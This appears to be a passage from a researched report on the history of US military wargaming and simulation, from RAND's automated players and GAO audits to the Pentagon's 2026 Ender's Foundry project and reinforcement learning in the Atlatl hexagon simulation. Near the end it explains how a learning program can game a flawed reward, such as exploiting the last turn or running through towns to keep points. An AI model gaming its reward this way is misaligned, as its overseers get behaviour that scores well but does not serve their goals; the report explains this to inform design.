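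Alain Enthoven, who led the Pentagon's systems analysis in the 1960s, had called the contest between judgement and computers "a red herring", and GAO largely agreed. It accepted the use of models but asked the Pentagon to present their assumptions alongside the results, so that decision-makers could see whose judgement they were accepting. The Pentagon replied that its existing arrangements were satisfactory. In *DOD Simulations* (1987), GAO suggested that every report of a simulation's results include a statement about validation. GAO's records list that recommendation as closed without being implemented.

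### Programs in place of players

In 1978, while GAO was studying the models, the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed how the country analysed nuclear strategy and proposed combining models with wargames. It found that wargames captured politics and human behaviour but could not be repeated under controlled conditions, because players who know how a crisis ended cannot replay an earlier decision as if they didn't. Simulations were repeatable but included almost no behaviour. The Pentagon funded RAND to build a system with the strengths of both, which became the RAND Strategy Assessment System (RSAS).

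*Automated War Gaming* (Shukiar, 1985) describes the prototype, in which RAND replaced the human teams with programs that followed written rules. One program acted for red, another for blue and a third for all other countries, while a separate simulation moved the forces and calculated the results of the fighting. The red and blue programs each had several levels, like a real chain of command. The top level stood in for the national leadership and chose a war plan. The middle levels coordinated the plan worldwide and across Europe, and the lowest ran the campaign in one theatre.

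The programs were inactive most of the time. At each tick of the clock, the system checked a list of conditions, and when one of them held, it stopped the clock and ran the corresponding program. Shukiar prints part of the rules for a Soviet deployment in Central Europe. After ordering the deployment, the theatre program went back to sleep, in RAND's phrase, until one of three conditions was met. If the forces were in position, it moved on to the next step. If the deadline had passed, it requested more time from the level above. If something had happened that the plan did not allow for, such as the first use of nuclear weapons in a conventional war, it reported this to the higher level, which could relax the limits or substitute another plan.

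When a problem reached the national level, the program assessed each theatre. It then decided whether to escalate and whether to change its objectives, chose a strategy, and selected a set of plans to match. Before giving orders, it forecast the results of the old and new plans by running the simulation several days ahead with each, then resetting the simulation clock. If the new plans missed their targets in the forecast, it tried others. If none was suitable, it stopped the exercise and displayed a message to that effect.

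Red's programs had no access to blue's data, so the forecasts used an estimate of the enemy. RAND planned several versions of each side's leadership, which its staff nicknamed Sams and Ivans. One Sam would do anything to avoid nuclear war. An Ivan that assumed a docile Sam was supposed to revise that estimate after a harsh response. RAND had designed this feature but not yet implemented it when Shukiar described the system. Even the finished version would have followed human-written rules, unlike later agents trained by reinforcement learning.

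With programs on both sides, the RSAS ran a simulation rather than a wargame. People could also step in at any level, or replace the national leadership and choose the plans themselves. Either way, they could use only plans written in advance. RAND invented a programming language fairly similar in appearance to English so that military specialists could read and correct the rules. Shukiar still listed writing enough good war plans among the project's main technical risks.

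### What became of Sam and Ivan

RAND used the system in its own research on NATO's defences and then supplied it to government offices, including the Joint Staff's Capabilities Assessment Division. *Adapting the RAND Strategy Assessment System to Force Assessment Studies* (Howe, Shlapak and Jones, 1991) reports that the system proved valuable for many of the division's assessments. The trial was partly meant to show that analysts could adjust the RSAS to agree with the models and games the division already used. This agreement made the new system easier to accept, but it was not evidence that either the RSAS or the older models resembled war.

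Davis (1989), in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents*, made a stronger case for the automated players. Most combat simulations buried the enemy's strategy in their data, where few people questioned it. With a program playing the enemy, an analyst could change the strategy and see how much depended on it, which in Central Europe was a great deal. Davis called the potential of such programs "enormous, even revolutionary", but had an interest in their success, having directed the RAND centre that built them.

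In the 1990s RAND developed the RSAS into the Joint Integrated Contingency Model (JICM), which became a standard campaign model. *JICM 3.0* (Fox and Jones, 1998) introduces it to new users as a "global analysis and war gaming system". JICM kept the worldwide combat simulation and the scripted war plans, while the programs that imitated national leaders remained mostly a research tool. The end of the Cold War probably contributed. Years of work had gone into modelling the Soviet leadership and its likely decisions, and little of that could be used for Iraq or North Korea without new rules. Users who only wanted to compare forces and budgets also did not need simulated leaders.

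After the programs ended, Davis and Bracken (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, again proposed using AI to help players and simulated leaders understand how a nuclear-armed adversary might misread a crisis.

### A base of sand

Davis was also one of the harshest critics of the Pentagon's models. In *The Base of Sand Problem*, Davis and Blumenthal (1991) called the department's approach to building and using them "fatally flawed". They thought the Pentagon was too excited about faster computers and networks, and not interested enough in whether the models were right. Its criteria for accepting a new model often had nothing to do with evidence. A model might be acceptable because it gave the same answers as the old one but faster, favoured the weapon its owners wanted, or matched the impressions of the most senior officer concerned.

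They also argued that officers learned false lessons from models. Games for major exercises divided the map into hexagons and gave each one an average terrain, so a hexagon with a usable road through bad country could appear impassable. Many models underestimated the effects of surprise and fast manoeuvre, and officers who used them concluded that an attack would always fail without a large advantage in numbers. Western planners also limited the speed of simulated Soviet attacks to what their own armies considered realistic, although Soviet doctrine called for faster ones.

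When NATO considered deep cuts to its forces in 1989, policymakers asked for the smallest number of divisions that could still hold the front. The analysts' answers ranged from 15 to 45, and at first they did not discuss the uncertainty or admit that they disagreed. In November 1990, as the United States considered attacking the Iraqi army in Kuwait, most of the available models could represent American forces only on the defensive.

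That autumn, according to the Dupuy Institute, the press reported official estimates of 20,000 to 30,000 American dead and wounded in a war with Iraq, said to come from Pentagon computer models. In the war, about 150 Americans were killed in battle and fewer than 500 were wounded. The institute promotes its own combat model, and the government never confirmed the estimates, so this is weak evidence against any particular model. Still, it is consistent with the success of Mark Herman's adapted board game, which had predicted very few American losses.

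Davis and Blumenthal admitted that readers might accuse them of polemic, and many of their examples came from their own experience. They had spent their careers building models and wanted the Pentagon to keep building them. They proposed an Office of Military Science to pay for historical research, experiments and comparisons between models. The office would not approve models centrally, because they thought a model could only be suitable for a particular study. The Pentagon never created an office on that scale. Congress remained concerned about the department's joint analysis and used the defence authorisation law for 2015 to order an independent study, which RAND (2016) carried out. The Defense Science Board criticised campaign models again in 2021.

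### JSIMS and JWARS

In the 1990s the Pentagon put much more money into making the services share their simulations. By then each service had its own, built by different people for different purposes. Engineers had linked some of them to exchange data, but the combination was expensive and complicated and could represent no more than the individual models did.

The Joint Simulation System (JSIMS) was meant to replace this arrangement for training commanders and their staffs. GAO's *Military Training* (1995) found that it was still at the conceptual stage. The Pentagon expected a first version in 1999 and the full system by 2003, but Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz cancelled it in December 2002, the month the programme delivered its first version. The programme office closed on 1 October 2003.

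The test results supported the cancellation. The Department of Defense testing office's report, *Joint Simulation System (JSIMS)*, lists problems installing the software, starting the linked models and keeping them running. Even small scenarios ran too slowly, and the connection to real command systems was unreliable. People close to the programme also blamed its organisation. Tiron's *Pentagon cancels program with 'checkered' past* quotes an insider who said that any programme with "joint" in its name started with "three strikes against you".

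Nextgov's *Military delays war training* (2003) puts the cost at $800 million over seven years. Erwin, who dates the start to 1994, and Aviation Week's *Pentagon Rethinks Joint Simulation And Training* both put it at about $1 billion over a decade. The different starting dates may explain part of the gap.

The Joint Warfare System (JWARS), which was for analysis rather than training, got further than JSIMS. The Pentagon approved it in May 1995, and the Department of Defense budget document *Joint Analytical Model Improvement Program (JAMIP)* records that the Joint Staff and the services had agreed to make it their common model. When Joint Forces Command took it over in 2005, officials said it could simulate a 90-day theatre-wide campaign in a few hours and repeat the run to show how much the results varied, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JFCOM Assumes JWARS*. Hahn (2006), in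 *Analysis system changes name, expands scope*, reports that it was renamed the Joint Analysis System and that there were plans to use it for natural disasters as well.

The Pentagon ended JWARS in 2010. The fullest account of why is a software forum post by a programmer who had worked on it for 13 years. *The End of JWARS* (dmacqueen, 2010) puts the cost at more than $110 million over 15 years and calls the decision political, claiming that the services "hate and fear" a model they could not easily adjust to get the results they wanted. The replacement, STORM, was an Air Force model with $8 million of naval code added. According to the post, it did not "sink the odd aircraft carrier" as JWARS did, but it lacked several of JWARS's features.

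This complaint comes from someone whose project had just been cancelled, and no official explanation is available to compare it with. StrategyPage's *Searching For An Acceptable Reality* (2013) puts the loss at a few hundred million dollars and attributes the failure to weak leadership and unclear goals. It adds that the Navy adopted STORM enthusiastically and the Army less so. Neither account suggests that JWARS failed for the same reasons as JSIMS, which did not work well enough to use. JWARS could run a campaign, but the services whose budgets depended on the results had their own models and could do without it.

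### DART and Deep Green

One military AI system did spread quickly at the start of the 1990s. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, American planners had to move an army to Saudi Arabia, some of it from bases in Germany. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had contractors build the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) with the help of working transport planners, who were using it within months. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* reports that DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time, and produced in hours plans that had previously taken weeks. DARPA later estimated that DART alone had more than repaid the agency's thirty years of investment in AI.

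Deep Green, which DARPA began in 2008, was supposed to do something similar for commanders in battle. Colonel John Surdu, who ran the programme, wanted a commander to sketch a course of action on a screen and have software turn it into a detailed plan. One component, Blitzkrieg, would simulate many courses the battle might take. Another, Crystal Ball, would use incoming reports to estimate which of these simulated courses was becoming more likely, so that the staff could prepare for it early. DARPA developed parts of the system, but headquarters never used the complete system.

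GAO's 1980 critique helps explain the difference. GAO separated problems that analysts can state precisely from what it called "squishy" ones, in which the mathematics itself rests on judgement. Moving an army is mostly the first kind of problem, because planners know the size of a tank and the capacity of a ship, and they can check a schedule before anyone acts on it. Deep Green needed a reliable simulation of combat and a good idea of what the enemy would do, so it had every weakness of the combat models, and a commander could not check its forecasts until the battle was over.

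DART also met an urgent wartime need, and its users helped design it. Its success shows that the US military could adopt AI within months when the tool solved a problem its planners already had. But DART had no enemy making decisions, so it was not a wargame and is not evidence that a program could have replaced the red players.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, the largest American test of new ways of fighting up to that time. It cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people. Some were troops at training sites, and about forty networked simulations represented the rest of the war. Blue, the American side, had to overcome a hostile state in the Persian Gulf region. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded red, the opposing side.

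When blue issued an ultimatum, Van Riper attacked first. Red sent its orders by motorcycle courier so that blue could not intercept them, then struck the fleet with a mass of cruise missiles and small boats. The simulation recorded the loss of an aircraft carrier and more than a dozen other ships. The officers controlling the exercise restored the fleet and carried on.

Van Riper objected mainly to the controllers' next orders. They told red to reveal some of its air defences so that blue could destroy them, and forbade it to fire on aircraft bringing in blue's troops. He stopped commanding red partway through and told the press that the exercise had been scripted, so it could not show whether blue's new concepts worked.

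Senior officers defended the decision to restore the ships. General Peter Pace, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that stopping on the first day would have wasted nearly two weeks of experiments. Thousands of live troops also had landings to practise and were available only on set dates. An umpire who lets a failed river crossing succeed uses the same reasoning, which holds if the analysts treat what follows as a separate test.

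Joint Forces Command's own final report, which became public only years afterwards, supports much of Van Riper's case about the later restrictions. It states that the controllers eventually constrained red "to the point where the end state was scripted", which ensured blue's victory. The report also favoured several ideas that blue had tried, including a permanent joint headquarters staff for each regional command, which the Pentagon then set up. Some of these findings did not depend on who won, because officers can learn whether a headquarters shares information well even in a scripted war game. But blue's victory under those conditions was not evidence that the concepts would defeat an enemy free to choose its own actions.

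The computers had little to do with the dispute. They calculated the damage from red's attack, and people then decided whether it would count. Admiral Ugaki had done much the same before Midway, in a war game run with umpires and dice.

### Why manual games survived

By the early 2000s the Pentagon had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on simulations that were supposed to change how it trained and planned, yet officers still played manual games on maps. One reason was that a staff could change a rule in a manual game overnight, whereas changing JWARS meant altering a program of more than a million lines. Players could also read a printed table and dispute it, but few of the officers who used CEM's results could have done the same with its k-factor.

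Hobbyists helped preserve the craft of wargaming. In 1953 Charles Roberts began selling the board wargame *Tactics*. By 1958 it had sold 2,000 copies and come within $30 of breaking even. Roberts then founded the publisher Avalon Hill, and over the following decades the hobby produced designers who also worked for the armed forces.

Manual games suited questions for which no data existed. OpAnalytics' *Background and History of Seminar War Games* describes NATO studies of 1999 and 2000 that used large discussion-based games to examine land and urban warfare in 2020. The Canadian Army did the same in 2001 and 2002 to plan its structure for about 2025. A campaign model would have needed figures for weapons that nobody had built. Players also had to guess, but everyone in the room could challenge their guesses.

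Manual games gave analysts an explanation of the players' decisions. The Canadian Army's analysts stopped their games at regular intervals to ask the players what they had concluded from the fighting so far, and wrote down the answers under the heading "Judgements and Insights". But the survival of manual games does not prove that they gave better answers. They were still as hard to repeat as the Defense Science Board had found them in 1978. Few sponsors checked the games' findings against later events, and some officers no doubt preferred manual games out of habit.

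## What have defence ministries promised since 2015, and what did they do?

Manual wargames had outlasted JSIMS and JWARS, but by 2015 the Pentagon's leaders thought wargaming was in decline. In February that year Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, wrote that American wargaming had "atrophied". After more than a decade of fighting insurgents, the Pentagon was again preparing for a possible war with a major power. In May Work issued a second memorandum, with instructions for funding games on subjects senior leaders cared about and reporting the results to them.

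The memoranda led to a fund, a committee and a database, all of which the Joint Staff now manages. The Wargaming Incentive Fund has received $10 million a year since 2015, according to GAO. Most awards have been between $200,000 and $500,000, so a year's money pays for roughly 20 to 50 games. In 2022 the fund received another $3 million for games about climate change. Offices have proposed about twice as many games as the fund has paid for, though some of the rejected proposals may have been weak. The sums are small compared with what the Pentagon was spending on quantitative studies in 1980.

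The committee, the Defense Wargaming Alignment Group, holds a secret-level conference call every month, and attendance is voluntary. Some officials told GAO they valued the calls for making contacts and hearing about other people's games. Others said the calls were mostly about administering the fund, and that they took part less because they were unlikely to get any of the money. The database, the Wargaming Repository, was supposed to show leaders which games the department had run and which it could run. It is incomplete because only offices that take the fund's money have to enter their games.

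It is hard to say how much wargaming revived as a result. US Central Command set up its own wargaming cell in 2016, and officials across the Pentagon told GAO that demand for games had held steady or grown since 2015. But GAO's data on individual games start in fiscal year 2017, after both memoranda, so they cannot show whether the number rose. The arrangements also did not require anyone to use a computer, so an office could win half a million dollars from the fund for a game played on paper maps.

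### The Marine Corps looks for a machine

The US Marine Corps wanted to use computers in its wargaming. At a trade show in 2017, Ross Monta, the officer managing its wargaming programme, described a plan for a centre at Quantico, Virginia, that could run 20 games a year, up from about 11. Two of the 20 would have 250 participants. Brigadier General Joseph Shrader, then head of Marine Corps Systems Command, said that wargaming had to get beyond "moving yellow stickies on a map".

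Marine Corps Times' *Marines look for IBM Watson-like artificial intelligence to plan large-scale wargames* (2018) reports that by December 2018 the Corps was asking industry for ideas on simulation, game design, data and visualisation. Colonel Walt Yates, who ran the command's training systems, said the aim was to use AI to run simulations up to 1,000 times. Planners could then estimate the probability of victory, the likely casualties and the supplies a mission would need.

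Running a simulation many times reduces the effect of luck. If a plan's true chance of success is 44 per cent, as in the river crossing, the success rate over 1,000 runs will usually fall within about 3 percentage points of that figure. Over 11 runs, the number of games the Corps could hold in a year, the margin is about 29 points, which is too wide to tell a good plan from a poor one. These margins account for luck but not for anything the simulation leaves out, such as the blown bridge.

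A simulation can be run many times without AI, and officials said in 2005 that JWARS could do this. AI becomes useful when every run requires decisions about each side's moves, because there are not enough officers available to play a thousand games.

The Corps went ahead with the building. In April 2023, GAO reported that the centre was projected to cost $79 million and was due for completion that summer. Officials expected it to double the number of games, which would meet the 2017 target. They told GAO that the obstacle was a shortage of secure rooms, since most of their games are classified. More secure rooms would allow more games of any kind, including manual games that use sticky notes.

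The AI has produced fewer results. National Defense's *Marine Wargames Blending AI with Human Thinking* (2023) describes a gaming system with AI in which a person still sets the initial strategy. Mainz, who was involved, told the magazine that the military would not accept a "black box" that told commanders how to win, and that such a machine would not make them better thinkers. His comments suggest that the system's limits were deliberate. The article connects the games to Marine Corps University's mission of teaching officers to think critically and make decisions, whereas Yates wanted probabilities and casualty estimates for planners.

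### The Defense Science Board's advice

In 2018 the Defense Science Board, the advisory committee that had proposed combining models with wargames forty years earlier, returned to the subject. Its task force took briefings for almost a year from the armed services, research centres, contractors and the car makers Ford and General Motors. The task force's report, *Gaming, Exercising, Modeling, and Simulation* (2021), sets out its conclusions and 16 recommendations.

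The task force found groups doing excellent work that had become isolated from one another and were often short of money. Above all, it found that the Pentagon had no good way to feed lessons from games and simulations into senior leaders' decisions about what to buy. Robert Work had tried to fix much the same problem in 2015.

It also found that leaders had mixed confidence in the campaign models the services used to help decide how to invest. The models could not properly represent a war fought on land, at sea, in the air, in space and on computer networks at once, and they were too slow for urgent questions. The board's summary does not say how many leaders had doubts, or about which models. Some of the task force's members worked for organisations that build simulations, such as Lockheed Martin, and might be expected to favour more spending on them, but it counts against the models that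 even this group found them inadequate.

To improve campaign models, the board recommended that the services invest in simple models that give quick answers, and that DARPA and the Pentagon's research office start a programme to build a new generation of models using AI. These recommendations could conflict. An official can check the assumptions in a simple model in an afternoon, but a model that has learned its behaviour from millions of simulated battles may be harder to question than the ones the leaders already distrusted.

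The board wanted one senior leader in charge of modelling and simulation, with the authority and money to direct it. It also wanted the services to agree on their first ten technical standards within 18 months, so they could reuse each other's work.

The Pentagon did not have to accept the board's advice, but some later measures were in line with it. In April 2021 the deputy secretary created an Analysis Working Group, with members from the Joint Staff, the policy office, the cost assessment office and the chief data officer's staff. In February 2022 the deputy secretary ordered that the analysis behind papers for the department's top leaders, including wargames, should be transparent, robust and well designed. The board had called experiments with joint concepts a "lost art", and the Joint Staff has since run several games in its Globally Integrated Wargame series. However, GAO found in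 2023 that no office was yet responsible for overseeing all of the department's wargames.

### The GAO audit and its ten recommendations

The House Armed Services Committee asked GAO to examine the Pentagon's use of analytic wargames. From August 2021 to April 2023, GAO's auditors looked at how widely the department used them, who ran them and how it ensured their quality. They gathered evidence from more than 50 organisations, including all 11 combatant commands (the headquarters responsible for US operations in a region or for a function such as transport). They also watched two large games, observed an online wargaming course and attended a practitioners' conference.

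To study the quality of wargames, GAO asked the services and commands which guides they followed, and officials named ten. One analyst looked for principles that the guides had in common and a second checked the work, which produced a list of 13. Pentagon officials generally agreed with the list. GAO did not test whether games that followed the principles produced more accurate findings, so the list reflects what practitioners believe makes a good game.

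The audit has other limits. To find out who ran the games, GAO chose many of its interviewees by judgement and referral, and it warns that findings from this sample cannot be generalised to the whole department. Much of the report consists of accounts from officials, who may exaggerate their need for staff and money. None of the audit's three questions was about the use of AI.

The Pentagon accepted all ten recommendations that GAO made in April 2023. Most of GAO's status updates on them date from December 2025.

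| No. | Responsible | What GAO recommended | Status | What the Pentagon reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secretary of Defense | Assess the use of internal and external wargame providers | Open | The National Defense University would do it; no update since |
| 2 | Secretary of Defense | Deal with any risks or gaps that the assessment finds | Open | Work would begin in 2024, after the assessment; no update since |
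| 3 | Secretary of Defense | Set up a department-wide way of sharing wargame data | Open | Paid the Institute for Defense Analyses for a study; no update since |
| 4 | Secretary of Defense | Choose an organisation to keep a master calendar of games | Open | Waiting for the data study |
| 5 | Secretary of Defense | Require offices to report planned games for the calendar | Open | Waiting for the data study and the choice of organisation |
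| 6 | Army | Evaluate standard training and qualifications for wargamers, and act on the findings | Open | Planned a formal skill code and more courses, if it got more money |
| 7 | Navy | The same | Implemented | Set qualifications in 2023 and created a two-week course in 2026 |
| 8 | Marine Corps | The same | Open | Expected its new centre to standardise training; no update since |
| 9 | Air Force | The same | Implemented | Set education and certification requirements |
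| 10 | Space Force | The same | Implemented | Set education requirements |

Closing three of ten recommendations in more than two and a half years is a poor record, but the five department-wide recommendations, all still open, are waiting on just two pieces of research. The second depends on the National Defense University's assessment, and the fourth and fifth depend on the data study. Either or both may be finished, since GAO reports only that the department has not provided an update. If so, the department could have shown progress by sending GAO a copy.

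Each of the three implemented recommendations needed action from a single service. The Navy could decide what a game director should know, and it now has separate requirements for directors, developers and analysts. A master calendar needs the cooperation of offices that do not answer to one another, and nobody has the job of making them cooperate. The need for cooperation cannot fully explain why some recommendations remain unfinished, because the Army and the Marine Corps had the same single-service task as the Navy and have not finished it. The Army said its plans depended on extra funding.

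The table is also a poor guide to the use of AI, because none of the ten recommendations mentions it. The Navy could meet its recommendation in full and still run every game with maps and dice, while an Army office whose recommendation is still open could be using a language model every week. The recommendations do affect AI indirectly. A program that learns from past games needs records it can read, so a missing data standard makes some uses of AI harder, and staff need training to judge what the program produces.

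In *Midway to Milliseconds*, the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation judges the record more harshly, calling the Pentagon's wargaming infrastructure "stubbornly analog" and asking Congress to fund a joint centre to oversee the department's games. In a related proposal, the group calls for a "Wargaming Czar" who would report directly to the secretary, standardise the use of AI and require offices to submit their data. It argues that the technology is available or on its way, but that the department lacks the organisation to use it and "another memorandum" will not fix this.

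GAO's table supports the group on one point, since the department-wide recommendations still open are the ones that a central office could push through. But officials told GAO that a "one size fits all" approach would limit what wargames can do. A standard set of AI tools might suit a game about missile stocks but be useless in one about an ally's politics. Davis and Blumenthal, who wanted more central research, had opposed central approval of models for a similar reason. A calendar and a common report format would put few limits on game design, so the case for centralising those is stronger than the case for standardising AI tools.

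### Britain and NATO

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2017 handbook, Britain's main official statement on wargaming methods, explains how to design and run a good game. American officials told GAO that it also helped guide their own wargaming, along with guides from the US war colleges and three privately published books.

Britain also published a defence AI strategy in 2022 and a defence review in 2025. Both cover the armed forces as a whole. A commitment to AI in such a document is an announcement, the lowest level of uptake, and it can lead to drones or office software without changing any wargames.

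British guidance also appears in the argument for AI. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a British manual's description of wargames as "typically at relatively low cost", under a heading that calls today's games costly and opaque. Both can be accurate. A few officers can work through a problem around a table in an afternoon, while the biggest American games take months to prepare and involve hundreds of people. AI that saves preparation time is much more useful for the big games.

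NATO has changed its definition of a wargame since 2017 to centre on the players' decisions, which affects any count of AI use in wargames. Allied Command Transformation's handbook classes the use of software to play both sides of a plan as analysis, so a NATO staff could do this every day and correctly report that it had used no AI in a wargame.

### Ender's Foundry

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered it to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) lists seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up the development of simulations that use AI, and to connect these simulations more closely with the people who develop and use weapons.

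The memo sets out who must do what, and when, more specifically than Work's memoranda did. Each project has one leader, who must show progress to the deputy secretary every month. Its future users had to take part in a first demonstration within six months, by 9 July 2026.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is responsible for the projects. Its head, Cameron Stanley, told Congress in May that all seven had started. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) describes Ender's Foundry as a simulation environment for inventing tactics and improving how people and machines work together, using data from live exercises. This description leaves unclear whether human players will make the decisions, so the project may produce simulations, wargames or both.

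DARPA is responsible for much of the work, through its DISCORD programme (Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses). Intelligence Community News' *DARPA releases DISCORD solicitation* reports that the programme "implements Ender's Foundry". DARPA wants software that finds many good strategies that differ from one another, whereas an ordinary optimiser finds one. If a commander always follows the single best answer, an enemy with similar software can predict the commander's decisions, and an enemy who can tamper with the software can steer them. A commander given several sound options has to use their own judgement to choose between them.

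G2Xchange's *Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses (DISCORD)* lists three parts: an engine that finds strategies, cooperation between people and machines, and experiments in adapting to live events. DARPA plans to pay several teams to build prototypes over two one-year phases. The programme belongs to a project that Hegseth announced in January 2026, so it cannot finish before 2028. The Defense Science Board recommended a similar research programme to DARPA in 2021, but the board wanted better models for deciding what to buy, whereas DISCORD is meant to find ways to fight.

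In May 2026 Ender's Foundry lagged some of the other projects. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that the office had already rolled out GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial language models, and had asked companies for proposals for Swarm Forge, a project on new ways of fighting with AI. For Ender's Foundry, it describes only the project's purpose. CDAO likewise lists 2026 milestones for GenAI.mil, Swarm Forge and a project on AI agents for military headquarters, but none for Ender's Foundry. The July demonstration may have taken place in private, because the leaders report to the deputy secretary and not to the public. The published evidence shows only that Ender's Foundry has been announced and that DARPA has invited bids, which puts the project near the bottom of the levels of uptake.

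GenAI.mil could affect wargames sooner, although nobody designed it for them. By May it had more than 1.2 million users, according to Stanley. An officer preparing a game can use it to draft a scenario or suggest moves for red without any wargaming programme, so this use wouldn't appear in a list of wargaming projects. But the number of users is weak evidence of how much they rely on it. When the platform reached one million users, they had entered nearly 40 million prompts, an average of about 40 each since it opened. The office had trained more than 30,000 people by May, about one for every 40 users.

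Stanley had much more to report about Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help find and choose targets. Stanley said that it had more than 50,000 users and that, with a related data platform, it had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Stanley was defending the office's own work before the committee that oversees it, but there is little doubt about the scale of use. The system grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 with the single task of spotting objects in drone video. Stanley credits its success to engineers who sat with the analysts and built tools around the way they worked, as DART's developers had done with transport planners in 1990. Analysts can also check the software's findings against the video, whereas nobody can fully check tactics from Ender's Foundry before a battle, a problem Deep Green also had.

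Hegseth's memo may put more pressure on wargames through its budget review than through Ender's Foundry. It orders the Pentagon's cost assessment office to review the funding of "exercises and experiments" that make no meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems. The Pentagon has described wargaming as a form of experimentation, so the order could cover games run on maps. The memo also treats testing and certification as possible "blockers" to remove, and says "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

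Tying funding to meaningful use of AI will appeal to people who think the services have stalled for a decade, because the Pentagon accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations and lost nothing by leaving seven unfinished. The danger is that offices will adopt AI to protect their budgets before anyone has checked that it improves the games. Much depends on what counts as meaningful use. Hegseth told CDAO to write criteria for sound experiments with AI. Loose criteria could let an office keep its money by adding a chatbot to a map game, while strict ones could cut funding for a good game that didn't need AI.

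## How does a program learn to fight a simulated battle, and why is a real wargame harder than Go?

The Pentagon wants Ender's Foundry to invent tactics in simulation, and the main technique for doing that is reinforcement learning. RAND's automated players of the 1980s followed rules that people had written, but a learning program starts with no tactics, so what it learns depends heavily on how its designers score its performance.

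### Learning on a map of hexagons

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School train programs to fight in Atlatl, a deliberately simple combat simulation in which infantry units contest one or two towns on a map of hexagons. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024), a doctoral dissertation by a Marine lieutenant colonel, describes the training in detail. Each unit starts with 100 points of strength and leaves the game when it falls below 50. Blue's score rises by one for each point of damage it does to red and falls by one for each point it suffers. On a map with only one town, holding it is worth another 24 points a turn.

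When a unit's turn comes, the program receives the whole map, with nothing hidden, as 18 grids that each hold one number per hexagon. One grid marks the unit about to move, another gives the strength of every red unit, and others show the terrain, who owns the town and how far the game has gone.

The program then has seven possible actions. It can choose any of the six neighbouring hexagons, or "pass". Choosing an empty hexagon moves the unit there, and choosing one with an enemy in it attacks that enemy.

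Black's standard reward formula takes the rise in blue's score since the last decision, counts any fall as zero, and multiplies the result by the fraction of its original strength that blue still has. If blue gains 30 points while at 90 per cent strength, the reward is 27. At 60 per cent strength, the same gain brings a reward of only 18, so the program collects more reward over a whole game if it keeps its units alive.

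A neural network estimates how much reward will follow from each of the seven actions. After an action, the training moves the estimate for it towards a target:

target = reward + 0.93 × (best estimate at the next decision)

Suppose a lone unit earns 24 points for entering a town and nothing for anything else. The network first learns that the final step is worth 24. It then learns that the step before is worth 0.93 × 24, or about 22, and the one before that about 21. The town's value spreads backwards across the map this way until the unit heads for the town from a distance.

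Early in training the program acts at random, because it has to reach a town by chance before it can learn that towns earn rewards. The share of random actions then falls steadily to 1 per cent. Black's programs trained for between 2 million and 10 million decisions, mostly against a hand-written opponent called Pass-Agg. This script attacks when its side is at least as strong as the enemy and otherwise moves toward the nearest town.

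The discount factor of 0.93 makes early rewards count for more than late ones. A side with ten units makes fifty decisions in five turns, and a reward fifty decisions away counts for 0.93⁵⁰ of its value, or less than 3 per cent. A long flanking march that brings a reward on the sixth turn is therefore hard to learn.

### How the wrong reward teaches the wrong tactic

Black also trained two specialist programs on narrower rewards. One was rewarded only for damaging the enemy, even when the attack was unwise. The other was rewarded for occupying towns and keeping its units together, and fought only when an enemy came within range. Over 100,000 test games each, the first averaged −18 points and the second −103. Both had learned the behaviour they were rewarded for, but they scored lower than a program trained on the standard reward, which averaged 22.

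Some mistakes in a reward are harder to foresee. Unless the reward corrects for it, a program has no reason to avoid moving units into enemy range on the last turn, because the game ends before the enemy can respond. A real battalion would still be exposed after that turn. Black's standard formula discourages the move with a bonus of 25 points at the end of the game.

Atlatl's rule for towns could be exploited in a similar way. A town belongs to the last side that entered it and keeps earning points for that side even after the unit has left. A program could learn to run through a town and leave it empty, since an empty town scores as well as a garrisoned one until an enemy unit arrives.

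*AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), warns that scoring a battle in victory points can produce implausible play if the designers get the balance wrong. Points awarded during play can also discourage a sound attack that loses units now but wins an important position later. The study proposes instead training several programs with different priorities, so that one is trained to save lives and fuel and another to do the most damage to the enemy. A commander can then compare the trade-offs of each priority without first having to agree on how many tanks a town is worth.

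### Twenty units against 361 points

Reinforcement learning produced programs that play Go at championship level. In Go, players take turns to place one stone on a board with 361 points, so a player never has more than 361 placements to choose from. If a side in Atlatl has 20 units with seven options each, the number of ways to play a single turn is

7²⁰ = 79,792,266,297,612,001

or about 8 × 10¹⁶. A computer that checked a million of these every second would need about 2,500 years to get through them all. Adding the enemy's reply, with 20 units of its own, raises the number to about 6 × 10³³. In Go, a move and a reply give at most 361 × 360, or 129,960 combinations.

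The comparison exaggerates the difficulty in some ways. Many of the combinations are illegal or pointless, and a learning program does not try them all. Atlatl's units also move one after another, so the program makes 20 choices from seven options each instead of one choice from 8 × 10¹⁶. But the value of the first unit's move still depends on what the other 19 do, and the program has to learn that from experience.

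Small changes in position also matter more in Go than in a wargame. Goodman and colleagues point out that moving one stone by one space can decide a game of Go, whereas moving an infantry company a few metres usually changes little. A program can therefore apply what it learned in one battle to many similar ones. A few metres can still matter, for example when a company steps out of a wood into view of the enemy.

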